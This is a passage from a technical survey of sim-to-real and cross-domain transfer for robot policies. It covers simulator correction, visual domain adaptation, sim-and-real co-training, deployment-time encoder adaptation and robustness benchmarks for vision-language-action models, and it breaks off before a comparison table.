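Chen and colleagues report that, with the same budget of 1 million source and 100,000 target steps, the reward-lowering version of DADIFF improved performance by 8.7% on average over 16 tasks. The largest gain was 42.3%, on a cheetah with a damaged back thigh. The filtering version performed nearly as well as value-guided filtering on the tasks that suited it, without the dynamics model that made value-guided filtering take more than three times as long to train.

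A harder version allows no live practice in either environment. The algorithm gets a large set of source recordings and usually 5,000 transitions from the target, as in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table shows the published totals divided by the number of tasks. "Pooled data" means IQL, a standard offline algorithm, trained on both sets of recordings without correction.

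| Method | Tasks | Pooled data | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action correction (Yan and colleagues) | 24, with changed gravity or limb size | 28 | 34 | 44 |
| Weighting by region (Xia and colleagues) | 32, with changed gravity or friction | 28 | 33 | 38 |

Both methods clearly outperform pooling. The two rows use different tasks and neither paper tested the other's method, so they are not evidence that action correction is better. Weighting by region had a larger lead, 29% over the best competing method, when Xia and colleagues disturbed the source dynamics by different amounts in different regions, the case they designed it for.

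Scores of 38 and 44 are only about as good as those of the policies that collected the target recordings. These were "medium" policies, which in ODRL have roughly a third to a half of an expert's performance. The main comparisons in the two papers also don't include a policy trained on the target recordings alone, so it is unclear whether the source data helped or caused negative transfer.

More target data can reverse the ranking of methods. When Yan and colleagues raised the number of target transitions from 5,000 to 100,000 on a walker with changed limbs, pooling improved from 31.5 to 75.6 and overtook action correction, which rose from 56.7 to 67.4. Action correction stayed ahead in the other three settings they tried. With less data, LoDADA held up fairly well on half of the 5,000 transitions but lost more performance when only 10–20% remained.

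Xia and colleagues also report the highest total among the methods they compared on medium-sized mazes. This is consistent with the failures in ODRL's live experiments, because the recordings for each new maze include successful runs to the goal, and learning from a demonstrated route is much easier than having to find one.

### Correcting the simulator

All the evidence so far comes from moving policies between simulators. Two teams working with physical robots instead used target data to change the policy's training environment.

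The traditional approach, system identification, adjusts parameters such as mass and friction until the simulator reproduces real recordings. It can only correct errors that those parameters describe. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, learn a correction to the robot's commands:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

The method first trains a humanoid policy in simulation to imitate human movements and records it running on the real robot. It then replays the recorded commands in the simulator and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, $\pi^{\Delta}$, which changes each command so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did, with a penalty for large changes. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, $\pi^{\Delta}$ learns to weaken the leg commands, and a jump that failed in reality now fails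 in the simulator too. The method then freezes $\pi^{\Delta}$, fine-tunes the original policy in the corrected simulator and runs it on the robot without $\pi^{\Delta}$.

Gao and colleagues tested the correction by replaying commands from one simulator in another. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts, in millimetres:

| Length of replay | No correction | System identification | Learned change to the next state | Learned change to the command |
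|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 19.5 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| 1 s | 80.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 |

Correcting the commands brought no benefit over a quarter of a second but halved the error over a full second. This is probably because the simulator still enforces the laws of physics after each correction, while errors in a next state predicted by a learned model can build up.

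Fine-tuning in the corrected simulator reduced the tracking error on the physical robot, a Unitree G1, from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing movement absent from the recordings. These robot tests cover only two movements and compare the fine-tuned policy only with the original.

Correcting all 23 joints required more than 400 recorded movements, but jumping and kicking during data collection overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The team instead corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

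Fine-tuning in the corrected simulator was essential. Gao and colleagues also tried computing each new command directly from $\pi^{\Delta}$, so that the real robot would make the old policy's intended movements. This method tracked the movements less accurately than the unchanged policy, because it matches only one step at a time and takes the robot into states where $\pi^{\Delta}$ has no data.

The method assumes that changing the joint commands can compensate for the simulator's error. This works well for weak motors, but changing a joint command can't make a simulated floor slippery. To handle such cases, Dai and colleagues replaced the simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They trained the network in simulation alongside a policy for a two-legged robot, then fine-tuned the network on about 30 minutes of data from the physical robot. They then trained the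 policy further using only the network's predictions.

With 15 kg on its back, the physical robot failed all five trials before adaptation and succeeded in four of five afterwards. On an oiled plastic sheet, it failed every trial before adaptation and succeeded in all five afterwards. In simulation, system identification nearly matched the network's success rate with the load (96% against 97%). On the slippery floor, it never succeeded, while the network's policy reached 99%. System identification had estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 from the same recordings the network used, when the true value was 0.25.

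A policy trained in a learned simulator can come to exploit the simulator's errors. When Dai and colleagues trained the network on recordings of a single good policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that actually fell over at once. They therefore recorded 20 different policies, including unfinished ones from earlier in training. In a simulated test with a fixed total of 40,000 transitions, the final policy's return rose from 0.15 when one policy collected the data to 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320, where 1 is roughly full performance.

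They also kept each practice run inside the network to two seconds. On the slippery floor, these short runs gave 94% success in simulation, compared with 13% for 20-second runs, in which prediction errors built up. A penalty for entering states where several copies of the network's output layers made differing predictions raised success from 78% to 94%, while a penalty ten times larger cut it to 60%.

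At 50 steps per second, 30 minutes of walking is about 90,000 transitions, close to the number ODRL allows for live practice. The 5,000 transitions in its offline tests would be less than two minutes of walking. Those 30 minutes also have to be collected with policies that do not yet work in the target environment. The original policy failed every trial with the load and every trial on the oil. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as their next problem.

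## Adapting to changed camera images and sensors

To record how a robot moves on an oiled floor, a team has to let it fall. When only the camera or the lighting has changed, useful data is easier to get, because much of it consists of pictures of the scene. The methods for this case assume that the states and the right action in each state stay the same, and that only the observation function changes:

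$$o_{\text{src}} = \phi_{\text{src}}(s), \qquad o_{\text{tgt}} = \phi_{\text{tgt}}(s), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s)\ \text{unchanged}.$$

The new image must also contain the information the policy needs. If someone moves the camera behind the rack and the rack hides the cup, no correction to the image can reveal the cup.

The four main approaches need different data and produce different things:

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
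|---|---|---|
| Image translation | Images from the simulator, usually with unpaired real images | A network that makes one kind of image look like the other |
| Feature alignment | Source demonstrations and target images, sometimes with a few target demonstrations | An encoder that gives both kinds of image similar features |
| Co-training | Many simulated demonstrations and a few real ones | One policy trained on both |
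| Encoder adaptation | A trained policy and either its own new experience or a demonstration | The same policy with a corrected vision encoder |

### Making simulated and real images look alike

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) converted real images into simulated ones with a network, RCAN, that had never trained on a real image. They rendered each simulated scene both with random textures and lighting and in a plain style, with uniform colours for the tray and arm and a fixed light. RCAN learned to turn the random version into the plain one. A real photograph then acts as one more random style, which RCAN also converts to the plain style. A grasping policy trained only on plain images uses the converted image to choose an action.

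The policy picked up unseen objects in 70% of attempts, almost double the rate of a policy trained directly on randomised images. After further training with 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, about the same as a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. However, the robot has to run the translator at every step.

*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) translates in the other direction, making simulated images realistic during training, so the robot needs to run only the policy. It learns from unpaired images because the simulated scenes have no matching photographs. A generator $G$ produces images, and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. But any realistic image can pass this test, even if $G$ has removed a cup that was in the simulated scene.

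CycleGAN, the method they built on, adds a generator $F$ that translates back, and penalises any difference between the original image $x$ and $F(G(x))$. This helps, but $G$ can erase the cup and still hide enough information in the picture for $F$ to restore it. Rao and colleagues therefore also compare the value $Q$ of the same action in all three images:

$$\big(Q_x - Q_{G(x)}\big)^2 + \big(Q_x - Q_{F(G(x))}\big)^2 + \big(Q_{G(x)} - Q_{F(G(x))}\big)^2 .$$

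Suppose closing the gripper has a value of 0.9 in the original image because the cup is between the fingers. If $G$ erases the cup, the value falls to 0.1, and if $F$ restores it, the value returns to 0.9. The cycle penalty is then zero, but the penalty on differences in value is $0.64 + 0 + 0.64 = 1.28$. This second penalty protects only features that affect the action's value, so the cup's colour can still change. That is harmless unless the robot is later asked for a cup of a particular colour.

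Rao and colleagues report that this method worked substantially better than earlier translation methods on two different grasping robots. It needs recorded real episodes with actions and rewards. Because it translates one image at a time, it does not correct for differences in physics.

A 2026 comparison suggests that generating translated images is often a mistake. *UniLatent* (2026) addresses the case where the robot arm changes but the camera does not, which alters the image much as a new scene would. It renders the source and target arms in the same pose and simulated scene, then trains an encoder on the source arm's images to match the features that a frozen, pre-trained encoder produces from the target arm's images. The policy trains on features from the source arm's encoder and runs on features from the frozen one.

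Over three simulated tasks and two new arms, this method succeeded in 76.0% of trials without any target demonstrations. Another version used the same aligned encoder but decoded its features into pictures of the target arm and trained a policy on those pictures. It succeeded in 44.5% of trials. The pictures looked right overall but contained errors around the wrist, the gripper opening and the objects. The gap was widest in stacking a cup into a bowl, where success fell from 65% to 15% on one arm and from 51% to 5% on the other. Using the pre-trained encoder for both arms without alignment led to an average success rate of only about 12%.

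### Matching features without pairs

*UniLatent* relies on paired images. Most work on aligning features uses no pairs and aims only to make the two sets of features similar overall.

The adversarial version has three networks. An encoder $g$ turns an image into features, a predictor $h$ turns the features into an action or a label, and a discriminator $d$ estimates the probability that the features came from the source. Training solves

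$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{d}\ \ L_{\text{src}}(h \circ g) + \mu\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[\log d(g(o))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[\log\big(1-d(g(o))\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{src}}$ is the error on labelled source data and $\mu$ sets the strength of the alignment. The discriminator gets better at separating the domains while the encoder learns to make that impossible. The target images need no labels. In terms of the Ben-David bound, this lowers the source error and the distance between domains, and leaves the best joint error $\lambda^*$ to chance.

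*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example where this goes as badly as possible. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. A simple rule that answers 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ is correct in both domains.

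Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Whatever the predictor answers for a given feature, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}} = 1 .$$

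A predictor with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1. The encoder has raised $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1.

An encoder that replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$ would have worked. The features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label would be 1 above ½ in both domains. The good and bad encoders have the same alignment loss and source error, and the unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either.

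Suppose a robot arm's encoder represents a cup's position on a kitchen counter, and cups are equally common on both sides. The encoder may give a real image of a cup on the left the same features as a simulated image of a cup on the right. The policy then has to take the same action in both states, so it reaches right. This always works in the simulator and always fails in the real kitchen, even though the features match perfectly.

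A different encoder could avoid the errors in this example, but alignment can also cause errors that no encoder can avoid. Suppose half of the simulated recordings need a grip from above and half a grip from the side, while the real kitchen needs the grip from above 90% of the time. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the chosen grips. A policy that is always right in the simulator will then choose the side grip half of the time in the kitchen, where only 10% of cases need it, so at least 40% of its choices will be wrong.

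Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. Let $d_{\text{JS}}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. When the correct labels $Y$ differ between domains by at least as much as the features $Z$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{src}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tgt}} \ge \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_{\text{src}}, Y_{\text{tgt}}) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_{\text{src}}, Z_{\text{tgt}})\Big)^2 .$$

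The lower bound on error is loose. It is only about 7% in the grip example and zero in the one-dimensional one. But it applies to any encoder, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a bound of this kind that such algorithms are "fundamentally flawed" when the label proportions differ. Label proportions usually differ in robotics, because a simulator can generate every cup position while the real demonstrations cover a few. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that an encoder can bring domains closer by discarding information, but that this introduces an error nobody can observe without target labels.

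In tests on images of handwritten and printed digits, adversarial alignment raised target accuracy within the first ten iterations. Target accuracy then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising, so a team monitoring only source accuracy would have no reason to stop training.

### Using the robot's pose to choose the matches

A few real demonstrations can rule out many bad matches. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, use them through optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of samples at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing simulated sample $i$ with real sample $j$ depends on their image features $z$ and on the pose $x$ of the robot's hand:

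$$C_{ij} = \alpha_1\, d(z_i, z_j) + \alpha_2\, d(x_i, x_j).$$

They would have preferred to compare actions, but the same movement can appear as different commands in the simulator and on the robot, whereas the pose means the same in both. Training alternates between finding the cheapest pairing $\Pi$ and adjusting the encoder to make that pairing cheaper. The loss is

$$L = \min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} + \epsilon\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij} + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,p) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,q),$$

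where $p$ and $q$ give every sample in a batch equal weight. The term with $\epsilon$ makes the problem quick to solve. Standard optimal transport requires a partner for every sample, which would force simulated images of the far end of the counter onto real images of the near end. Here the terms with $\tau$ only charge a price for leaving a sample unmatched.

The hand's pose does not indicate where the cup is, especially at the start of an episode, when the hand is always in about the same place. A sampling rule helps by drawing batches mostly from pairs of demonstrations in which the hand followed similar paths, since it was probably reaching for cups in similar places.

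Cheng and colleagues tested this with 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones, and also between pairs of simulators. They compared it with plain co-training, which mixes the demonstrations without aligning anything, and with a method that only brings the average features of the two domains together. "Uncovered" means conditions that appeared in the source data but not in the target demonstrations. The figures are average success rates:

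| Target and sensor | Target data only | Matching average features | Plain co-training | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, camera, covered | 48% | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| Simulator, camera, uncovered | 0% | 30% | 28% | 36% |
| Simulator, point cloud, covered | 38% | 46% | 62% | 68% |
| Simulator, point cloud, uncovered | 0% | 40% | 47% | 59% |
| Robot, camera, uncovered | 0% | – | 10% | 40% |
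| Robot, point cloud, uncovered | 17% | – | 50% | 67% |

Matching average features did worse than no alignment in three of the four simulated comparisons, as expected from the theory. Alignment guided by pose did better than plain mixing in all six rows. Its lead on the robot is large, but the camera result there covers only three tasks, and success on one of them rose only from 0% to 10%.

The choice of sensor also mattered. A point cloud is a set of 3D points from a depth camera and contains no textures or shadows. Policies trained only on simulated point clouds succeeded in 48% of the robot trials, while policies trained only on simulated camera images succeeded in none, though the two sets of tasks were not the same.

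### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Plain co-training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{real}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of each training batch that comes from the simulator. There is no translator or discriminator, and the simulator doesn't have to match reality closely.

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested co-training on simulated and real data. They used 50 real demonstrations for each of three kitchen tasks with a Franka arm, and 20 for each of three tabletop tasks with a humanoid. The simulated data came from an existing collection, which covered other scenes and mostly other tasks, and from "digital cousins", which are simulations with the same goal and kinds of object as the real task but not the same objects. Software expanded a few dozen human demonstrations into 1,000 to 10,000 per task.

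| Training data | Average success over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Closing a cabinet door inflates the averages, because success on that task rose from 10% to 100% with any simulated data. Over the other five tasks, using all the data raised success from about 52% to 80%, which is still a large gain.

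The simulated data also filled gaps in the real demonstrations. When Maddukuri and colleagues removed all real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the workspace and then tested there, digital cousins raised success from 11% to 28% on the arm and from 43% to 100% on the humanoid. On unseen objects, they raised success from 33% to 50% and from 10% to 80%, respectively.

Placing the simulated camera roughly like the real one, instead of using the simulator's default, raised success from 56% to 67% on an arm task and from 70% to 95% on a humanoid task. A rough match was enough, since the simulation left out the fisheye lens on the real humanoid's camera. The mixing ratio $\alpha$ mattered even more. On the humanoid's cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best $\alpha$ was 99%, but higher values lowered success to as little as 60%.

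Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in much more depth in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. A robot arm guided by two cameras pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. They trained more than 40 policies for the real arm, testing each in 20 trials, and 200 for a pair of simulators, one of which stood in for reality.

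With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised success from 2 of 20 trials to 14. With 50, success rose from 10 trials to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in every trial without simulated demonstrations. Training on the mixed data also worked better than pre-training in simulation and then fine-tuning on the real data. Adding more simulated demonstrations improved success only up to a limit, and raising that limit required more real ones.

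The paired simulators gave a rough rate of exchange. The error in the predicted actions followed

$$\text{error} \propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285}\; N_{\text{target}}^{-0.587},$$

so doubling the simulated demonstrations cut it by about 18%, and doubling those from the target cut it by about 33%. The exponents are specific to this task. Even so, a simulated demonstration costs so much less than a real one that the first option will often be cheaper.

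### Good policies can still tell the simulator from reality

Wei and colleagues looked inside their policies and found something other than the invariance that many researchers use to explain the success of co-training. *HyperSim* (2026), for example, a framework for moving manipulation policies from simulation to real robots, uses the same loss with $\alpha$ slightly below 1 and states that mixing the data encourages features that are invariant across domains.

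Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to tell from a policy's internal activations whether an image was simulated or real. In four policies, probes on the image features were right 100% of the time. That alone means little, because simulated and real images look different. But probes on the final layer, just before the action, were still right 74% to 93% of the time. If the policies did not use this information, the final layer would probably have retained less of it.

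Researchers used paired simulators to vary differences in images and physics separately. Making the images identical helped when the simulators had the same physics. When the physics differed, it lowered the success rate, and giving the policy a label for the environment restored it.

This is probably because the same push moves the block differently under different physics, so the same state needs different actions in the two environments. Suppose the features contain no information about the domain and a state is equally common in both sets of demonstrations. A policy that samples its actions then learns a mixture of the two behaviours, as it would from unlabelled recordings of careful and sloppy shirt folding. With $\alpha = 0.9$, nine out of ten pushes on the real table would be suited to the simulator. This is a milder form of the alignment counterexample, because here too the encoder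 merges situations that need different actions.

Co-trained policies nevertheless learn from the simulator. Wei and colleagues trained a policy on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, then compared its actions on the real table with those demonstrations. Most actions were closest to real demonstrations, and the rest resembled simulated ones. The researchers suggest that the policy uses what it learned from simulation in states that the real data do not cover, which would also explain why the benefit levels off.

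In contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that bringing simulated and real features together helped their policies. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Once a gripper holds a cup firmly, small errors in simulated friction hardly matter and the right action is the same in both domains, whereas every such error affects how a block slides across a table. Also, their evidence for a shared feature space is a two-dimensional plot in which simulated and real features overlap, but a probe might still separate them.

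Recognising the source of an image harmed policies trained on pooled data from many laboratories, because the camera angle indicated which task was likely. In the pushing experiments, both sets of demonstrations showed the same task, so the domain indicated little besides the physics. Making features fully invariant to the domain therefore seems to be the wrong goal when the physics differs. Features should match where the same action is right in both domains, but not elsewhere. Wei and colleagues advise matching the simulator's physics as closely as possible and giving the policy a label for the domain. Exaggerating the difference between the two domains when the policy samples its actions brought no further benefit.

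### Correcting the encoder after deployment

All of these methods prepare the policy for the target environment during training. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, instead adapt it while the robot is working, when no rewards or demonstrations are available. The robot still has a record of the commands it has sent, which can serve as labels without human annotation.

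Their network has an encoder $e$ with two heads. One chooses the action, and the other, $k$, looks at two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. During training, the encoder learns from the reward and from the prediction loss together:

$$\min\ \ L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\ell\big(a_t,\ k(e(o_t), e(o_{t+1}))\big).$$

After deployment, only the second term remains. The robot takes one gradient step on it for every action, updating the encoder and the prediction head but not the action head. Predicting the action has an advantage over predicting the next features, because an encoder could do the latter perfectly by giving every image the same features. It should also penalise an encoder that swaps left and right, because the arm would then appear to move opposite to its commands.

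Policies trained in simulation ran on a real arm with an uncalibrated camera, with 25 trials per condition. In a cube-pushing task, adaptation raised the success rate from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights. The tablecloth also increased friction, so part of the gain there may have come from adapting to the dynamics. In simulation, adaptation raised the success rate from 48% to 76% when object size, mass and friction changed together with the arm's position and speed.

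The choice of prediction task was critical. In a 3D maze with new textures or lighting, Hansen and colleagues compared action prediction with another self-supervised task, in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated. The table gives the return first with the encoder fixed and then with it adapting. Acting at random scores about −870 to −900.

| What changed | Rotation prediction | Action prediction |
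|---|---|---|
| Walls | −206 → −74 | −302 → −428 |
| Floor | −294 → −209 | −47 → −530 |
| Ceiling | 128 → 281 | 166 → −508 |
| Lights | −84 → 312 | 239 → −460 |

The returns varied a lot between training runs, but every row shows the same pattern. Action prediction, which had worked on the robot arm, made every policy here worse. The frozen action head was trained on the old features, and nothing in the loss keeps the encoder's output close to them. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the features needed to predict actions were too unrelated to those needed to navigate the maze. They had to find the right task by experiment, which is a drawback because the method is meant for changes that can't be foreseen.

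One demonstration per task from the new viewpoint gives a much more direct signal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, moved the main camera in the LIBERO simulations, and the success rate of π0.5 fell to 48.5%. They then froze the whole model and learned only a scale $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each of the 2,048 dimensions of the visual features $F$:

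$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta .$$

These 4,096 parameters raised success to 87.1%. A low-rank adapter inside the vision encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, while adapting the whole model with LoRA took 467 million parameters and reached 90.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the part of the model that plans and controls movement still worked, and that the problem was only its distorted input.

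The size of the correction is remarkable because it treats every image patch alike and cannot move information between patches. So the model must still have been recognizing the objects from the new angle. The position of the correction mattered more than the number of parameters. Learning extra input tokens instead, with 131,000 parameters, averaged 75.1% across changes of camera, lighting, texture and noise, below the unadapted model's 83.6%.

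The theory in the supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* does not explain the result. It assumes that the right action is unchanged, that similar features lead to similar actions, and that a simple linear correction can bring the new features back to the old ones. It bounds the change in the policy's behaviour by the distance between the corrected features and the average source feature. Setting $\gamma = -1$ and $\beta$ to that average makes the distance zero, but the policy would get the same features from every image. The demonstrations rule this out in practice, because a policy that cannot tell images apart cannot reproduce them.

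LIBERO is also a forgiving test of this, because policies can do well by replaying motions from training, which takes less accurate vision than finding a cup anywhere on a counter. π0.5 also had a second camera on the wrist, whose mounting did not change. On a physical Franka arm with a new camera position, Li and colleagues report consistent success on five tasks after a single demonstration, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They give neither success rates nor the number of trials.

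## How these policies perform in tests outside their training conditions

Measuring how well a policy performs outside its training conditions requires a test that differs from training in a known way and enough trials to trust the success rate. A video of a robot stacking blocks under a new camera does not show whether it succeeds nine times in ten or one time in three.

### Building a test

If a robot arm trained to put cups on a rack does worse in another kitchen, its developers can't tell whether the lighting, the counter or the cups caused the failures. They would learn more by changing one factor at a time, in steps. Turning the camera gradually, for example, would show whether the policy fails at two degrees or still works at thirty.

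Evaluations also need to separate zero-shot from few-shot results. To detect negative transfer, few-shot tests need a baseline policy trained only on the target data.

If a policy succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, the Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with that result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

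with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Eight successes in 10 trials give a range of 49% to 94%, so the policy might fail half the time. Eighty in 100 narrow the range to 71–87%. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

Testing two policies from the same starting arrangements makes each trial more informative. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies on 1,506 simulated tasks, with one attempt at each task. In the tests with a changed camera, the new policy succeeded on 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. If the two were equally good, each of those 80 tasks would be equally likely to favor either policy, and a split of 71 to 9 would almost never happen. For another pair, built on a different base model, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

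### Seven changes to LIBERO

The standard LIBERO tests closely resemble the training demonstrations, and many policies now succeed in over 90% of trials. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the tasks in seven ways. The table gives the average loss for the ten policies in their initial tests, which changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Examples | Average loss of success |
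|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, or at a new angle | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | Random offsets to the joints | 60 points |
| Image noise | Blur, jitter | 40 points |
| Layout | Extra objects, target moved | 30 points |
| Light | New colour, direction or shadows | 30 points |
| Wording | Longer or more roundabout instructions | 25 points |
| Background | New textures on walls and table | 23 points |

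Adding a wrist camera makes a policy much more robust to changes in the main camera's view. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. New lighting also affects such policies less because the wrist camera's close-up view changes little.

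New wording probably causes only a fairly small loss because the policies often ignore their instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks and got much worse only on the long tasks. Fei and colleagues then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

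Two changes at once did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removed its own fixed share of successes, then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 90% of normal trials, 60% with a moved camera and 45% with a moved arm, it should succeed in 30% with both, assuming the two changes reduce success independently. Over 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently fell below predictions made this way. Tests that change one factor at a time are good for finding causes of failure, but their results overstate how well a policy will do in a new kitchen, where many things change together.

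Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with the same kinds of variation. Success on the full benchmark of 10,030 tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the weakness to camera changes came largely from the training data. With a new starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

### Five levels of difficulty

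The remaining weakness may arise because the extra LIBERO-Plus demonstrations do not show an arm how to start from a different position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERO-X* that these demonstrations re-render LIBERO's original movements in altered scenes.

Their own benchmark uses 2,520 new human demonstrations of 600 tasks, with about six tasks in each scene, so a policy can't infer its task from the scene alone. They fine-tuned five models on this data and tested them on five levels, each of which adds a change to the previous ones:

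| Level | What it adds | Average of five models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly different object positions | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Much larger changes of position | 29.6% | 53.2% |
| 3 | Objects swapped, irrelevant ones added | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, sizes and unseen objects | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% |

Level 1 is close to the training conditions, so its low scores mostly reflect how hard the training tasks are to learn from about four demonstrations each. The drop from level 1 to level 5 is a better measure of brittleness, and for π0.5 it is 47 points. Rewording lowers the success rate by 3.3 points on average, which is more than a quarter of the successes left at level 4. π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of trials with unseen objects and 28.9% of trials with confusing lookalikes in the scene.

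The time limit affects these numbers too. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt at 1.1 times the average human time. The success rate rose noticeably with a slightly longer limit and levelled off beyond 1.3 times the human average, so more time would not have fixed most of the remaining failures.

LIBERO-Gen instead groups tests by their distance from the training conditions, with separate tiers for familiar conditions, new combinations and new domains. π0.5 was again the best model in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces the benchmark. The model scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations.

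### A simulator checked against a real arm

A policy might score poorly in simulation because of poor graphics or unrealistic physics. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *REALM* by running nearly 800 pairs of matching trials, with one trial in each pair on a real Franka arm and the other in their simulator. The policies' progress in the simulator correlated strongly with their progress on the real arm. The researchers checked this for changes to images, objects and movements, but not to the instruction.

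They then tested three VLA models on ten tasks under 15 changes. Each attempt earned a score $r$ between 0 and 1 for the stages completed, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. They measured the effect of a change $p$ by how far it moved the average score, over $M$ models and $T$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{RMSD}(p)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^{\,p}_{m,t}-r^{\,\text{default}}_{m,t}\big)^2}.$$

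An unseen object had the largest effect, followed by a new object position and added clutter. Instructions that required knowledge of the world or of human needs came next. A changed viewpoint ranked only eighth, and light and blur were near the bottom.

The lower ranks may be unreliable, because squaring the differences makes random variation look like an effect and each average comes from only 25 attempts. If scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.4, a change with no effect would still produce an RMSD of about $0.4\sqrt{2/25}$, or 0.11. The smallest RMSD for a purely visual change was about 0.12.

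Camera changes were the worst problem in LIBERO-Plus but only a moderate one in REALM, probably because the REALM models had trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings with unusually varied viewpoints. Which shift hurts performance most therefore depends on what stayed constant during training, although unfamiliar objects and new object positions caused trouble in both REALM and LIBERO-X.

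### Policies that predict the next images

A VLA model maps the history $h_t$ of observations and instructions directly to an action. A world action model also predicts future observations, usually as video. Some of these models generate both together, and others predict the future and then find an action that leads there:

$$\text{VLA: } p(a_t\mid h_t), \qquad \text{world action model: } p(h_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;g(a_t\mid h_t,h_{t+1}).$$

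The policy starts from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. The generator has already learned from web video how hands and objects move, so it mainly has to learn from the robot data which commands produce a given movement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared the two kinds on LIBERO-Plus. GE-Act and Cosmos-Policy are world action models. All figures are success rates in per cent:

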